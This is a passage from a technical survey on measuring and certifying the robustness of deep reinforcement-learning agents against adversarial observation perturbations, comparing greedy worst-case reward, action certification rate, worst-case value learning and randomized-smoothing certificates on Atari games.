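In the two-step example with actions A, B and C, the clean totals are 10, 9 and 5. If the bounds leave all three actions possible, GWC takes C and ends with 5 points. AWC also evaluates B, including the −10 that follows, and returns −6.

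If both the agent and the environment are deterministic, AWC cannot exceed the worst-case reward, because the search includes every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause. If the bounds are loose, the search may also include sequences that no attacker could cause, so AWC can be far below the worst-case reward. In a random environment, the guarantee no longer holds in this simple form, since the lowest total from a search is not an expected reward.

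In a deterministic task, AWC can also never be higher than GWC, because the AWC search includes the path used to compute GWC.

The search grows exponentially with episode length. If every set contains k actions, an episode of T steps has kᵀ paths. Steps with only one possible action add no branches, so agents with many certified steps require less computation. But even if 980 of an episode's 1,000 steps have one possible action and the other 20 have two, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, paths to check, while GWC follows just one. Oikarinen and colleagues computed AWC only for a short opening stretch of the Atari game Freeway.

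### Action certification rate

The action certification rate (ACR) is simpler still. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in their 2020 paper as the share of an agent's actions that no perturbation within the budget can change. In terms of possible-action sets, it is:

ACR = (number of steps at which Γ(s) contains one action) / (total number of steps)

The step in the Left, Stay and Right example is not certified, because Stay is also possible. If the other 49 steps of a 50-step episode are certified, the agent's ACR is 0.98.

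ACR is the share of steps that a particular bounding method can certify, so the true share of safe steps may be higher. If ACR is 0, the method could not certify any step, but there may still be actions that an attacker cannot change.

ACR also does not measure how much reward an agent loses when its action changes. Suppose an agent drives along a cliff for 1,000 steps, and the only uncertified step is an early one where a perturbation could make it drive over the edge. Its ACR is 0.999, but that one perturbation can end the episode with almost no reward. The certificates for later steps would not help, because the agent would never reach those states.

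In Pong, by contrast, moving the paddle up or down may make no difference to the score while the ball is travelling away from the agent. An attacker could change many of these actions without making the agent lose a point, but each uncertified step would still lower the agent's ACR.

RADIAL training takes this difference into account. Its penalty for overlapping intervals is small when two actions have similar values and large when one is much worse, while SA-DQN's penalty does not vary in this way. In Pong, with a budget of 1/255, Li and colleagues measured an ACR of 1.000 for SA-DQN and 0.898 for RADIAL-DQN. Both agents kept the perfect score of 21 under each of two gradient attacks.

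Li and colleagues also reported ACR for agents trained with their own method, CAR-DQN, which trains the agent's value estimates to be accurate even under the worst perturbation. One version searches for that perturbation with PGD, and another uses IBP bounds. The table shows their results in RoadRunner at the same budget. The last column gives the lower of the average rewards under PGD and MinBest attacks over 50 episodes.

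| Agent | ACR | Clean reward | Lower reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN | 0.994 | 46,224 | 45,990 |
| WocaR-DQN | 0.956 | 43,686 | 45,636 |
| SA-DQN, trained with bounds | 0.819 | 46,372 | 44,960 |
| CAR-DQN, trained with bounds | 0.760 | 49,398 | 47,526 |
| CAR-DQN, trained with PGD | 0 | 49,700 | 43,286 |

The CAR-DQN agent trained with bounds has the highest reward under attack, although its ACR is lower than that of three other agents. The version trained with PGD keeps about 87% of its clean reward, although none of its steps are certified. The table shows that ACR does not predict even the rewards under these two attacks, though a stronger attack might change the order of the agents.

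Li and colleagues attribute the zero to the training method. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so training against it minimises an underestimate of the largest possible error. IBP overestimates that error, and minimising the overestimate also makes the network easier to certify.

ACR determines the reward under attack in one special case, when every step of an unattacked episode is certified. An attacker then cannot change the first action, so the agent reaches the same second state, and the same holds at every later step. The episode reward therefore equals the clean reward. SA-DQN comes very close to this in Freeway, where its ACR rounds to 1.000, so its clean reward of 30.0 is almost completely certified. The CAR-DQN agent trained with PGD earns more there under attack, 33.7, but its ACR is 0, and that reward is only an upper bound on its worst case.

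If the ACR is below 1, a tester has to find out what happens after the agent's action changes. GWC does this by taking the changed action and collecting the rewards that follow, but it explores only one of the possible paths.

### Why the algorithm needs discrete actions

GWC works for Atari agents because the network has a separate output for each action. The tester can compute an interval for each output, discard any action whose interval lies entirely below another's, and compare the rest.

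An agent that controls a robot chooses joint forces from a continuous range, not from a list of actions. Its network typically outputs a preferred force for each joint, so the certified bounds give a range of forces instead of a value for each action. The four-legged Ant has eight joint forces, so its possible actions fill an eight-dimensional box. Testing only ten settings per joint would mean trying 100 million combinations at every step.

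To find the worst action in the box, the tester would also have to train a separate value function, as the Robust Sarsa attack does, and search for the action with the lowest value. If the value function is poor or the search fails, the agent could look more robust than it is. GWC avoids this problem by not running an attack.

Certified bounds are still useful for continuous actions because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they can guarantee that an action changes by no more than a certain amount. But they don't guarantee how much reward the robot loses. Oikarinen and colleagues reported rewards under the MaxDiff attack, rather than GWC, for their own robot agents.

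## How closely greedy worst-case reward tracks the true worst case

Greedy worst-case reward (GWC) takes little compute and is in the same units as the episode reward, but it only estimates the true worst-case reward, R_wc, and can be too high or too low.

### Two orderings and a missing one

Suppose that the agent and the environment are deterministic and every episode starts in the same state. The episode reward then depends only on the sequence of actions. Let F be the set of sequences that some attacker within the budget can force, and let P be the set of sequences that the certified output bounds cannot rule out. The bounds never exclude a real possibility, so P contains all of F. The three measures are then:

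- R_wc is the lowest reward in F.
- Absolute worst-case reward (AWC) is the lowest reward in P.
- GWC is the reward of one particular sequence in P.

Two orderings follow:

AWC ≤ R_wc  and  AWC ≤ GWC

No such rule connects GWC and R_wc. Their difference has two parts:

GWC − R_wc = (GWC − AWC) − (R_wc − AWC)

Neither bracket can be negative. The first is the error from not planning ahead, which raises GWC, and the second is the error from loose bounds, which lowers it. These errors can cancel, so GWC can match R_wc even when neither error is zero.

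In the two-step example with actions A, B and C, GWC takes C and ends with 5 points, which is 11 more than the true worst case of −6. The bounds correctly allow all three actions, because an attacker can force any of them. AWC is also −6, so the whole error comes from the greedy choice.

The Left, Stay and Right example can also show the opposite error. The bounds there rule out Right because its upper bound of 1.4 is below Left's lower bound of 1.5. If a cruder method gave Right an upper bound of 1.7, the bound would still be valid but would no longer rule Right out. GWC would then choose Right, which has the lowest clean value, even though no attacker within the budget can cause that action. If Right ends the episode, this one loose bound can make the score badly wrong.

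Tighter bounds can even lower GWC. Suppose that in the two-step example no perturbation could cause C, and C was in the set only because the bounds were loose. GWC is 5 with the loose bounds. With tighter bounds that exclude C, the greedy search selects B, the next reward is −10, and GWC drops to −6. Tighter bounds can only raise AWC or leave it unchanged, because they remove sequences from P.

### The check on Freeway

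Oikarinen and colleagues compared greedy worst-case reward (GWC) with absolute worst-case reward (AWC) on the first 80 steps of Freeway, a game where the player guides a chicken across a road and earns a point for each crossing. They ran a RADIAL-DQN agent for 20 episodes at each perturbation budget ε and counted how often it earned a point. With ε at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 grey levels (one level is 1/255), GWC and AWC agreed in every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes. In the other three, GWC was 1 and AWC was 0.

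Some of this agreement was automatic. If GWC is 0, AWC must also be 0, because AWC cannot exceed GWC and Freeway has no negative rewards. If every possible-action set contains a single action, there is only one path to follow, so the two measures are equal. Over full games at ε = 1/255, the RADIAL-DQN agent has an action certification rate (ACR) of 0.998. At that rate, only about one in six 80-step stretches contains an uncertified step. Most episodes at the smallest budget therefore probably had only one possible action at every step.

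The comparison also cannot show whether the bounds are loose, because AWC and GWC use the same possible-action sets, and loose bounds could make both scores too low. GWC may not have overestimated R_wc in the three disagreements, because the path on which AWC lost the point may have needed an action that no attacker could force. An episode in which both measures equal 1 is more conclusive, since R_wc is then at least 1.

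This is weak evidence that GWC tracks AWC in general. Freeway has only three actions, and the agent had been trained to have tight bounds. It scores about 33 points in a full game, so 80 steps cover roughly one crossing. A collision in Freeway only delays the chicken, whereas a mistake in RoadRunner can lose the agent a life. Planning ahead should matter more in games where a bad position takes longer to reduce the reward, and AWC is hardest to compute in those games.

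### Scores on four Atari games

Oikarinen and colleagues also computed GWC over full episodes of four games at ε = 1/255. The table compares GWC with the reward under a 10-step PGD attack, which Sun and colleagues describe as a version of MinBest. All figures are averages over 20 episodes.

| Game | Agent | Clean | PGD attack | GWC | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,109.0 | 1,102.5 | 0.5 | 0.000 |
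| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,196.5 | 0.976 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 | 0.981 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-A3C | 1,036.5 | 975.0 | 851.5 | 0.718 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.25 | 0.998 |
| Pong | A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 | 0.000 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1.000 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0.894 |
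| Pong | RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0.755 |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 0 | 0.000 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 0.602 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 0.994 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 31,885 | 0.923 |

For ordinary DQN agents, GWC is the lowest possible score in all four games. The attack also reached that minimum in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, which confirms the GWC values there. In BankHeist, the attack reduced the score to 29.5 points.

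RADIAL-DQN scores about the same on both measures in every game. In RoadRunner its GWC is higher than its clean reward. R_wc can never exceed the clean reward, so a GWC above the clean reward would overestimate R_wc, but the difference here is within sampling error.

Reward under PGD and GWC disagree completely for the ordinary A3C agents and for SA-DQN in RoadRunner. The PGD attack may have been weak, in which case a stronger attack would bring the agent's reward down to near its GWC. Or the bounds may have been loose, and GWC followed a path that no attacker could force. Both explanations could be partly true. They cannot be distinguished from the scores alone, because the reward under PGD is only an upper bound on R_wc, and GWC is not a bound at all.

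### Stronger attacks on the same games

Later attacks help decide between the two explanations. Sun and colleagues attacked the released SA-DQN agent in RoadRunner at the same budget, with 30 gradient steps per observation. Under PA-AD, the most damaging attack they tried, the agent still averaged 38,652 points, compared with 46,440 without an attack. Liang and colleagues trained their own SA-DQN agent, which scored a similar 38,432 points under PA-AD.

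These attackers removed about a sixth of the agents' reward, whereas a GWC of 0 suggests that an attacker could remove all of it. Loose bounds therefore look like the better explanation for SA-DQN's GWC of 0. About 40% of its steps were uncertified, so the greedy algorithm could often have chosen an action that no perturbation can cause. But PA-AD can miss the strongest attack, so the agent's true worst-case reward could still be far below 38,652.

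For the ordinary A3C agents, a weak attack is more likely. Nobody seems to have tried the later attacks on the same agents, but there are results for the closely related A2C. In Pong, Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to lower an A2C agent's score from 20 to −13, with about an eighth of the budget in the table. In BankHeist at 1/255, Liang and colleagues lowered an A2C agent's reward from 1,228 to 636 with PA-AD and to 67 with a 10-step PGD attack.

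Those A2C agents observed four stacked frames, while the agents in the table observed one, so the comparison is indirect. But the A3C agents' results support the same conclusion. When Oikarinen and colleagues raised the PGD budget to 5/255, the A3C agent's score fell to −17.85 in Pong and 115 in BankHeist. The same agents probably lose some reward to the best possible attack at 1/255.

The results for RADIAL agents mostly support their high GWC scores. Sun and colleagues found that, at 1/255, PA-AD lowered RADIAL-DQN's reward in RoadRunner only from 39,102 to 38,214. It lowered RADIAL-A3C's reward in the same game from 30,854 to 30,550, and did not lower it in BankHeist. Their clean scores are lower than those of Oikarinen and colleagues, so they probably tested earlier versions of the agents.

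The Freeway results are harder to explain. SA-DQN's ACR rounds to 1.000, so its reward should stay at about 30 under any attack. Yet Liang and colleagues trained an SA-DQN agent, also with a clean reward of 30.0, whose reward fell to 27.2 under MinBest and 20.1 under PA-AD at the same budget. The reward of their RADIAL-DQN agent fell from 33.1 to 18.5 under PA-AD, although Oikarinen and colleagues computed a GWC of 33.25 for their own RADIAL-DQN agent.

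If both sets of tests were correct, the retrained agents must have been much less certifiable than the originals. Liang and colleagues report neither ACR nor GWC for them, so this is a guess. Either way, a GWC score describes one set of trained weights in one test setup, and may not hold for other agents trained by the same method.

### How to settle a disagreement

When GWC is far below the reward under attack, a tester can check the path of states and actions behind the GWC score. At each uncertified step, the tester searches for an allowed observation that makes the agent take the path's action. If the search succeeds at every step of a deterministic episode, the perturbations form a working attack, and R_wc cannot be higher than GWC. For SA-DQN in RoadRunner, that would prove a worst-case reward of exactly 0 from that starting state.

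If the search finds no perturbation that causes the action, one may still exist, so the tester would need tighter bounds or an exact solver to rule it out. The tester can then drop the action from the set and compute GWC again. Even one impossible action invalidates the rest of the path, since no attacker can bring the agent to the later states by that route. The corrected score would still come from a greedy path, so a higher GWC would only remove the earlier evidence that the agent is unsafe, without showing that it is safe.

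A suitable search already exists. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, tested agents whose gradients were zero almost everywhere, which made ordinary gradient attacks useless. One of their attacks tries 1,000 random starting points, takes one gradient step from each, and keeps the perturbation that makes the agent choose its lowest-valued action. This is the greedy rule behind GWC, applied to actions that the tester has actually managed to cause. The two methods therefore approach the same set of actions from opposite sides:

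actions found by search ⊆ actions an attacker can force ⊆ possible-action set

If the first and last sets are equal, the bounds are exact at that step. If they differ, the tester can use the extra actions to decide where to look more closely.

GWC can also be too high, which is easier to detect. An attack that brings an agent's average reward clearly below its GWC proves this error, as long as both tests use the same agent, budget and starting states. None of the PGD results in the table is clearly below GWC. For SA-DQN in BankHeist, the lowest reward that Sun and colleagues reached with any attack was 1,233, slightly above its GWC of 1,196.5.

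### Larger budgets

Oikarinen and colleagues computed greedy worst-case reward (GWC) only at 1/255, and their results at 5/255 come from the 10-step PGD attack. Wu and Vorobeychik attacked the released agents again at 5/255 with four attacks, including a 30-step PGD attack, and reported the lowest reward for each agent.

| Game and agent at ε = 5/255 | 10-step PGD | Lowest of four attacks |
|---|---|---|
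| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21 | −17.7 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,182.5 | 581.5 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 23,820 | 7,195 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 3,350 | 985 |

A better search took the Pong agent from a perfect score to near-total defeat. A measure that needs no attack would have been useful here, but GWC is least informative at large budgets. Wu and Vorobeychik point out that IBP's bounds are relatively loose, so they are meaningful only when ε is small. As ε grows, the intervals widen and overlap until most actions seem possible. An agent with a GWC of 0 at ε = 5/255 might therefore be either weak or strong.

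### Does GWC favour agents trained with bounds?

RADIAL training shrinks the overlaps between the actions' certified intervals, and the GWC algorithm searches for those same overlaps, so one could object that a high GWC mainly shows that an agent is easy to certify. In Oikarinen and colleagues' results, every agent with an ACR of 0 has a GWC within a point of the lowest possible score, including A3C agents whose reward barely fell under PGD attacks.

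An agent can be hard to certify and still resist attacks fairly well, like the CAR-DQN agent that Li and colleagues trained with PGD. Its ACR in RoadRunner was 0, so its GWC would probably be close to 0 too. GWC would then not distinguish it from an ordinary DQN agent, whose reward falls to 0 under the same kind of attack.

Training with bounds does not guarantee a high GWC. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a second version of RADIAL-DQN, which minimises a proven upper limit on the training loss under attack. In RoadRunner, its clean reward was 40,815 and its GWC was 0. The PGD attack lowered its reward to 4,240, so the low GWC pointed to a real weakness. SA-DQN, whose training computes bounds differently from RADIAL's, still got a high GWC in three of the four games.

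The bias therefore matters most when comparing agents trained with bounds to agents trained in other ways. A tester can reduce it by using several bounding methods on each agent. Every valid method gives true limits, so the tester can keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound for each action. The resulting sets of possible actions are no larger than those from any single method.

Certification figures vary between studies. The ACR for SA-DQN in RoadRunner at 1/255 is about 0.47 in the original paper, 0.602 in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, and 0.819 in tests by Li and colleagues. Differences in the trained weights, the bounding method or the test setup could contribute, and GWC would be sensitive to the same differences.

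### Relying on the agent's own judgement

Because the greedy algorithm relies on the agent's own value estimates, it may take a harmless action and miss a disastrous one.

Errors in an agent's value estimates matter for GWC only when they put two possible actions in the wrong order. Oikarinen and colleagues found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated its future reward during an episode of Freeway. They attribute this to its training, which requires a fixed gap between the value of the best action and the values of the others, even when the actions are nearly equivalent. An overestimate that added the same amount to every action's value would leave the order unchanged, so GWC would take the same path.

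Suppose that in the Left, Stay and Right example, Left leads to a crash that the agent's value estimates miss. The agent values Left at 2.0 and Stay at 1.6, so it normally goes left and crashes. The GWC calculation follows Stay, the lower-valued of the two, and the agent survives. GWC is then higher than the clean reward, and therefore higher than R_wc, so an agent with poor value estimates can look more robust than it is.

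### GWC and ACR compared

Oikarinen and colleagues consider GWC more informative than ACR because ACR does not measure reward. In their Freeway results, for example, the second version of RADIAL-DQN has an ACR of 1.000 but scores only 21.75 points, with or without an attack. The standard version has an ACR of 0.998 and a GWC of 33.25. ACR alone would rank the worse player first, although comparing the clean rewards would correct the mistake.

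The Pong results are less favourable to the claim. SA-DQN has an ACR of 1.000 and RADIAL-DQN 0.894, yet both have a GWC of 21. RADIAL-DQN's uncertified steps may be harmless, but GWC follows only one path through them, so a score of 21 does not prove it. SA-DQN's ACR is stronger evidence because, if every step is certified, its worst-case reward is exactly 21.

On RoadRunner, SA-DQN has a GWC of 0 but an ACR of 0.602. If the GWC is 0 because of loose bounds, the ACR gives a fairer impression of a partly robust agent. Showing that one measure tracks the worst case better would require knowing R_wc for agents on which the two disagree. Oikarinen and colleagues did not have R_wc for full episodes, so their results support using GWC alongside ACR, not in place of it.

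### Later use

GWC does not seem to be widely used. Liang and colleagues mention it in 2022 as an estimate that relies on a greedy strategy and needs interaction with the environment, but they tested their own Atari agents with PGD, MinBest and PA-AD. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) uses the same four games as Oikarinen and colleagues and reports ACR along with rewards under PGD and MinBest. Li and colleagues kept those three measures in 2025.

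Other researchers have relied more on either proofs or attacks. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) evaluates agents in Freeway, Pong and BankHeist with Policy Smoothing, a method that certifies the reward of agents whose observations contain added random noise. Andam and colleagues used a large population of attackers in their 2026 tests.

ACR has stayed in use longer, partly because it suits networks designed to be easy to certify. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses networks whose outputs each change by at most ε when each input value changes by at most ε. Such a perturbation can lower the top action's score by at most ε and raise another's by at most ε, so a step is certified if the top score leads the next by at least 2ε.

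Under the same rule, GWC would take very little computation for these agents. The possible-action set would contain every action whose clean score is within 2ε of the highest, so there would be no need to propagate intervals through the network. The greedy choice among those actions would be as short-sighted as before.

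## Certified lower bounds and learned worst-case values

The greedy search behind GWC is short-sighted because it ranks actions by values calculated as if nobody will disturb the agent later. Two remedies require no attack. The first is to learn values on the assumption that an attacker will keep interfering. The second is to add random noise to the agent's observations, which makes it possible to prove a lower bound on its reward.

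### The worst-case Bellman equation

Liang and colleagues use values of the first kind in WocaR-RL. Let C(s) be the set of actions that an attacker within the budget can cause in state s. The worst-case value W(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent gets if it takes action a now and the attacker does its worst from the next step on:

W(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ min over a′ in C(s′) of W(s′, a′) ]

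Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward and E averages over the next state s′. The equation for ordinary Q-values uses the agent's own next choice instead of the minimum.

Like the recursion for V(s), this formula, applied repeatedly, converges to the same solution from any starting guess when γ is below 1. Taking a minimum over the same set cannot widen the largest gap between two guesses, and multiplying by γ shrinks it.

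In the two-step example with γ = 1, the worst-case values are 10 for A, −6 for B and 5 for C. A greedy search that ranks actions by these values takes B and ends with −6, the true worst case, whereas GWC ends with 5.

Nobody can compute C(s) exactly for a large network, so WocaR-RL uses the set of possible actions derived from certified output bounds. Any extra actions in this set can only lower the minimum, so the exact solution would be a valid lower bound on the agent's discounted worst-case value. It would be the discounted counterpart of absolute worst-case reward (AWC), but would not require the exponential search that AWC does.

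But WocaR-RL trains a neural network to approximate the solution, and the network's estimate can be too high or too low, so it isn't a certified lower bound. The network trains on episodes without an attacker, which seldom reach the states an attacker would steer the agent towards. If the agent rarely takes B, the network may never learn about the −10 that follows.

A tester could limit the harm by using the network only to choose the path. At each step, the search would take the possible action with the lowest learned value, then add up the rewards the environment actually gives. In a deterministic task, that total could not fall below AWC even with a bad network, and a good network would bring it closer to AWC than GWC is.

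### A robust value function or a cautious rule

Pessimistic Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng proposed, uses a similar minimum to protect the agent. The agent takes the action with the best worst case over M, the set of true states that fit its history:

a = the action with the highest value of [ min over m in M of Q(m, a) ]

The value function's learning target contains the same kind of minimum, so if the agent is robust, either the value function or the cautious rule could be responsible. Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two in November 2026 by training a second value function, PB-GT, using the ordinary learning target and data collected with the cautious rule. They tested both value functions with the cautious rule and with the usual greedy one.

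The main test used a 5 × 5 grid and 500 training runs. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching the gold and loses 10 for hitting the bomb. An episode stops after 1,000 steps. The last column shows the average, over all runs, of each run's lowest reward across 21 learned attackers and a test without an attack.

| Value function | Rule at test time | Clean reward | Lowest of 22 tests |
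|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7.35 | −968.88 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7.45 | −950.40 |
| PB-GT | Cautious | −732.38 | −848.28 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15.14 | −975.80 |
| Pessimistic | Cautious | −687.34 | −744.33 |

With the greedy rule, the pessimistic value function is no more robust than the ordinary one. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the cautious rule, which improved the lowest result in 89.6% of runs with the pessimistic value function and 76.4% with PB-GT. The average gains are split more evenly, with 102 points from switching PB-GT from the greedy rule to the cautious one and another 104 from then switching to the pessimistic value function.

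A continuous version of the grid gives clearer support. Under an attack that tries 32 perturbations per step, PB-GT averaged −16.12 with the greedy rule over ten runs. With the cautious rule, it averaged 1.86 over five runs, compared with 0.82 for the pessimistic value function.

Caution considerably reduces the agent's reward on the small grid. Even without an attacker, the agent cannot be sure that its observation is correct, and on average it has to allow for three or four possible cells, some of them next to the bomb. In 69.7% of clean episodes, the fully pessimistic agent wandered until time ran out. In 268 of the 500 runs, its lowest result came from the test without an attack. When the agent acted greedily on the same value function, it usually reached the gold, and its median reward was 7.09.

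A robustness score therefore applies to a value function combined with a rule for choosing actions. A tester who evaluates the network with one rule and deploys it with another has measured a different agent from the one deployed. The pessimistic values are also a poor substitute for W as a score. Sun and Zheng showed that repeatedly applying their learning target need not converge, so the learned numbers may not be the value of any policy.

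### Why noise limits an attacker

Randomised smoothing gives a certified lower bound on reward for a modified version of the agent. In the basic version of the method, the smoothed agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in its observation at each step, then acts on the result. The attacker can still shift the observation before the agent adds the noise, but a shift much smaller than σ makes little difference to what the agent is likely to see.

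Suppose the agent wins a one-step game with probability p when nobody interferes. An attacker shifts the observation by δ, whose Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The noisy observations now come from the same bell curve with a different centre. The two curves overlap, and the probability of winning cannot fall below:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula describes an arrangement in which the agent wins on one side of a flat boundary and loses on the other, and the attacker pushes straight towards the losing side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, implies that no other arrangement is worse. The argument depends only on the overlap of the two curves, so it holds for any network, however large.

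The first column below gives the size of the shift in units of σ. The last column is for an agent that wins all 10,000 test episodes, which shows with 95% confidence that p is at least 99.97%.

| Shift ÷ σ | Certified wins if p = 90% | Certified wins after 10,000 wins out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 99% |
| 2 | 24% | 92% |
| 3 | 4% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 28% |

Even if the agent has a perfect record, the certificate is weak once the shift reaches about four times the noise level σ. A tester can increase σ, but the agent then has to play with noisier observations.

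### CROP: certifying actions and searching over paths

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) applies smoothing to single actions and to whole episodes, with a Euclidean budget ε for each step in both cases.

For single actions, the agent averages each Q-value over many noisy copies of its observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's full range of values runs from 0 to 1. No perturbation shorter than r can change the action, where:

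r = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

The factor of one half accounts for a perturbation lowering the best action's value and raising the other's at the same time. With q₁ = 0.7, q₂ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, the certified radius r is about 0.039. Wu and colleagues estimate the averages from 10,000 noisy copies and allow for sampling error at 95% confidence. With this many samples, they can certify an action only if its average exceeds the next action's by at least about 2.5% of the full range.

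Replacing the second-best action with the third-best in the same formula gives the budget at which the third-best action becomes possible, and lower-ranked actions work the same way. This gives the set of possible actions at every budget. CROP's local certificate for the whole episode searches these sets much as AWC does, from one starting state in a deterministic game. The search begins at ε = 0 and jumps to the next budget at which some action becomes possible. If rewards are never negative, it can drop any path whose total has already reached the lowest result so far.

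Wu and colleagues ran this search on the first 200 steps of Freeway. For a RADIAL-DQN agent with ε = 1.2, it certified 2 points at σ = 0.75 but only 1 point at σ = 1.0. They also ran a 10-step PGD attack from the same starting state. Over a wide range of budgets, the reward under attack equalled the certified bound, so it is the worst-case reward for that starting state at those budgets, provided the certificate holds. Some agents with identical rewards under attack had very different certificates.

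The statistical confidence of the search is a weak point because each state has its own 5% chance of error. For N attackable states, the guaranteed confidence is 0.95^N. Wu and colleagues argue that N is usually small because real attackers can disturb only a few steps, but their own budget allows a perturbation at every step. For a single path of 200 steps, the guaranteed confidence would be about 0.004%. A tester could fix this by requiring more confidence at each state. Reaching 95% overall for 1,000 states would less than double the margin for sampling error.

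Computing time is harder to reduce. Averaging over 10,000 noisy copies took 2 to 9 seconds per state, and some searches took four to five days. In Pong, the search certified more than zero points only for small budgets.

### CROP: certifying the episode as a whole

CROP's global certificates avoid the search by treating the whole episode as one function of all the noise. An attacker with budget ε at each of H steps can shift the full sequence of observations by at most ε√H. This gives a lower bound on the smoothed agent's expected reward:

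expected reward under attack ≥ clean expected reward − (J_max − J_min) · √(2/π) · ε√H / σ

J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible episode rewards. For a 500-step episode, the subtracted term exceeds the range of rewards once ε passes 0.056σ. Wu and colleagues say this bound is too loose for practical use.

Their second global certificate bounds a percentile, such as the median. The p-th percentile under attack is at least the p′-th percentile without an attack, where:

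p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H / σ )

At ε = 0.1σ and H = 500, the certified median is roughly the reward the agent exceeds in 98.7% of clean episodes. Wu and colleagues estimate it from 10,000 noisy episodes with 95% confidence. With that many episodes, ε can be at most about 0.15σ, because above that even the lowest observed reward is too high to serve as a bound. The rewards under their PGD attack never fell below the certified values, and the percentile bound was much closer to those rewards than the bound on the expected reward was.

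An agent could earn nothing in 49% of episodes and still have a high median reward. Wu and colleagues also warn that their proof for the global certificates assumes the perturbations are fixed in advance, so it does not cover an attacker who reacts to the game.

### Policy smoothing: one budget for the episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved a certificate that does cover such attackers. Their attacker has one Euclidean budget B for the whole episode:

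√( ‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + … ) ≤ B

It can spend this budget on a few critical steps, such as those when the ball is near the paddle in Pong. It can also base each perturbation on everything that has happened so far, including the noise the agent has already added. If the smoothed agent wins with probability p without an attack, it wins under attack with probability at least:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B / σ )

This is the one-step formula with B in place of the single shift, but it needs a new proof because the sequence of noisy observations no longer follows a shifted bell curve when later perturbations depend on earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. They then show, working backwards through the episode, that in the worst possible game, spreading the budget over several steps is no better than using it all on one number in the first observation. The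 strongest attack in a real game may be quite different, but it cannot push the probability below the bound.

The bound applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including "the episode reward is above x". For rewards that are never negative, adding up the certified probabilities over all thresholds x gives a bound on the expected reward:

expected reward under attack ≥ ∫₀^∞ Φ( Φ⁻¹(P(reward > x)) − B / σ ) dx

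The theorem also extends CROP's percentile bound to attackers that react. An attacker with budget ε at each of H steps uses at most B = ε√H in total, and substituting this value into the theorem gives exactly CROP's formula for p′.

Kumar and colleagues computed certificates with 95% confidence from 10,000 episodes per agent. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, the smoothed agents' certified reward was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under an actual attack. This shows that smoothing helped, but it compares two different agents. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents, the rewards stayed well above the certified bounds. Either the bounds were loose or the attack was weak, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim to know which.

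A smoothed agent is hard to attack because it acts on a single random draw of noise. Even if the attacker finds a perturbation that works on average over 128 noise samples, the agent may still do something else on the draw it gets.

The certificate failed in a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The theorem has to cover games in which one perturbation affects every later reward, but in Pong each point is almost independent of the ones before it. If an attacker spends a budget of σ on each of 21 rounds, the total budget is √21σ, or about 4.6σ. Each round on its own could have a certified win rate of 99%, but at the total budget the certificate for an outcome of the whole game is at most about 13%.

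### ReCePS: certifying the reward directly

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, keep the smoothed agent and the episode budget but replace the thresholds with an optimisation problem. An attack changes how likely each possible episode is. A divergence measures the distance between the probabilities with and without the attack, and the budget and the noise together limit it to some value κ. The certificate is the lowest expected reward over all sets of probabilities within that distance:

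expected reward under attack ≥ max over ν > 0 and η of ν · ( η − E[ f*(η + κ − J/ν) ] )

J is the reward in a noisy episode without an attack, and f* is a function that depends on the chosen divergence. Every choice of ν and η gives a valid bound, though imperfect optimisation can make it lower than necessary. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to choose ν and η, then 10,000 new ones to compute the bound with 99% confidence. Their method accepts a limit on either the Euclidean norm of the changes or the sum of their absolute values (the ℓ₁ norm).

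Mu and colleagues report higher bounds than policy smoothing at large budgets, especially in Freeway. They say policy smoothing's bounds are lower because its thresholds discard information about the rewards. In CartPole, their method took 0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039 for policy smoothing.

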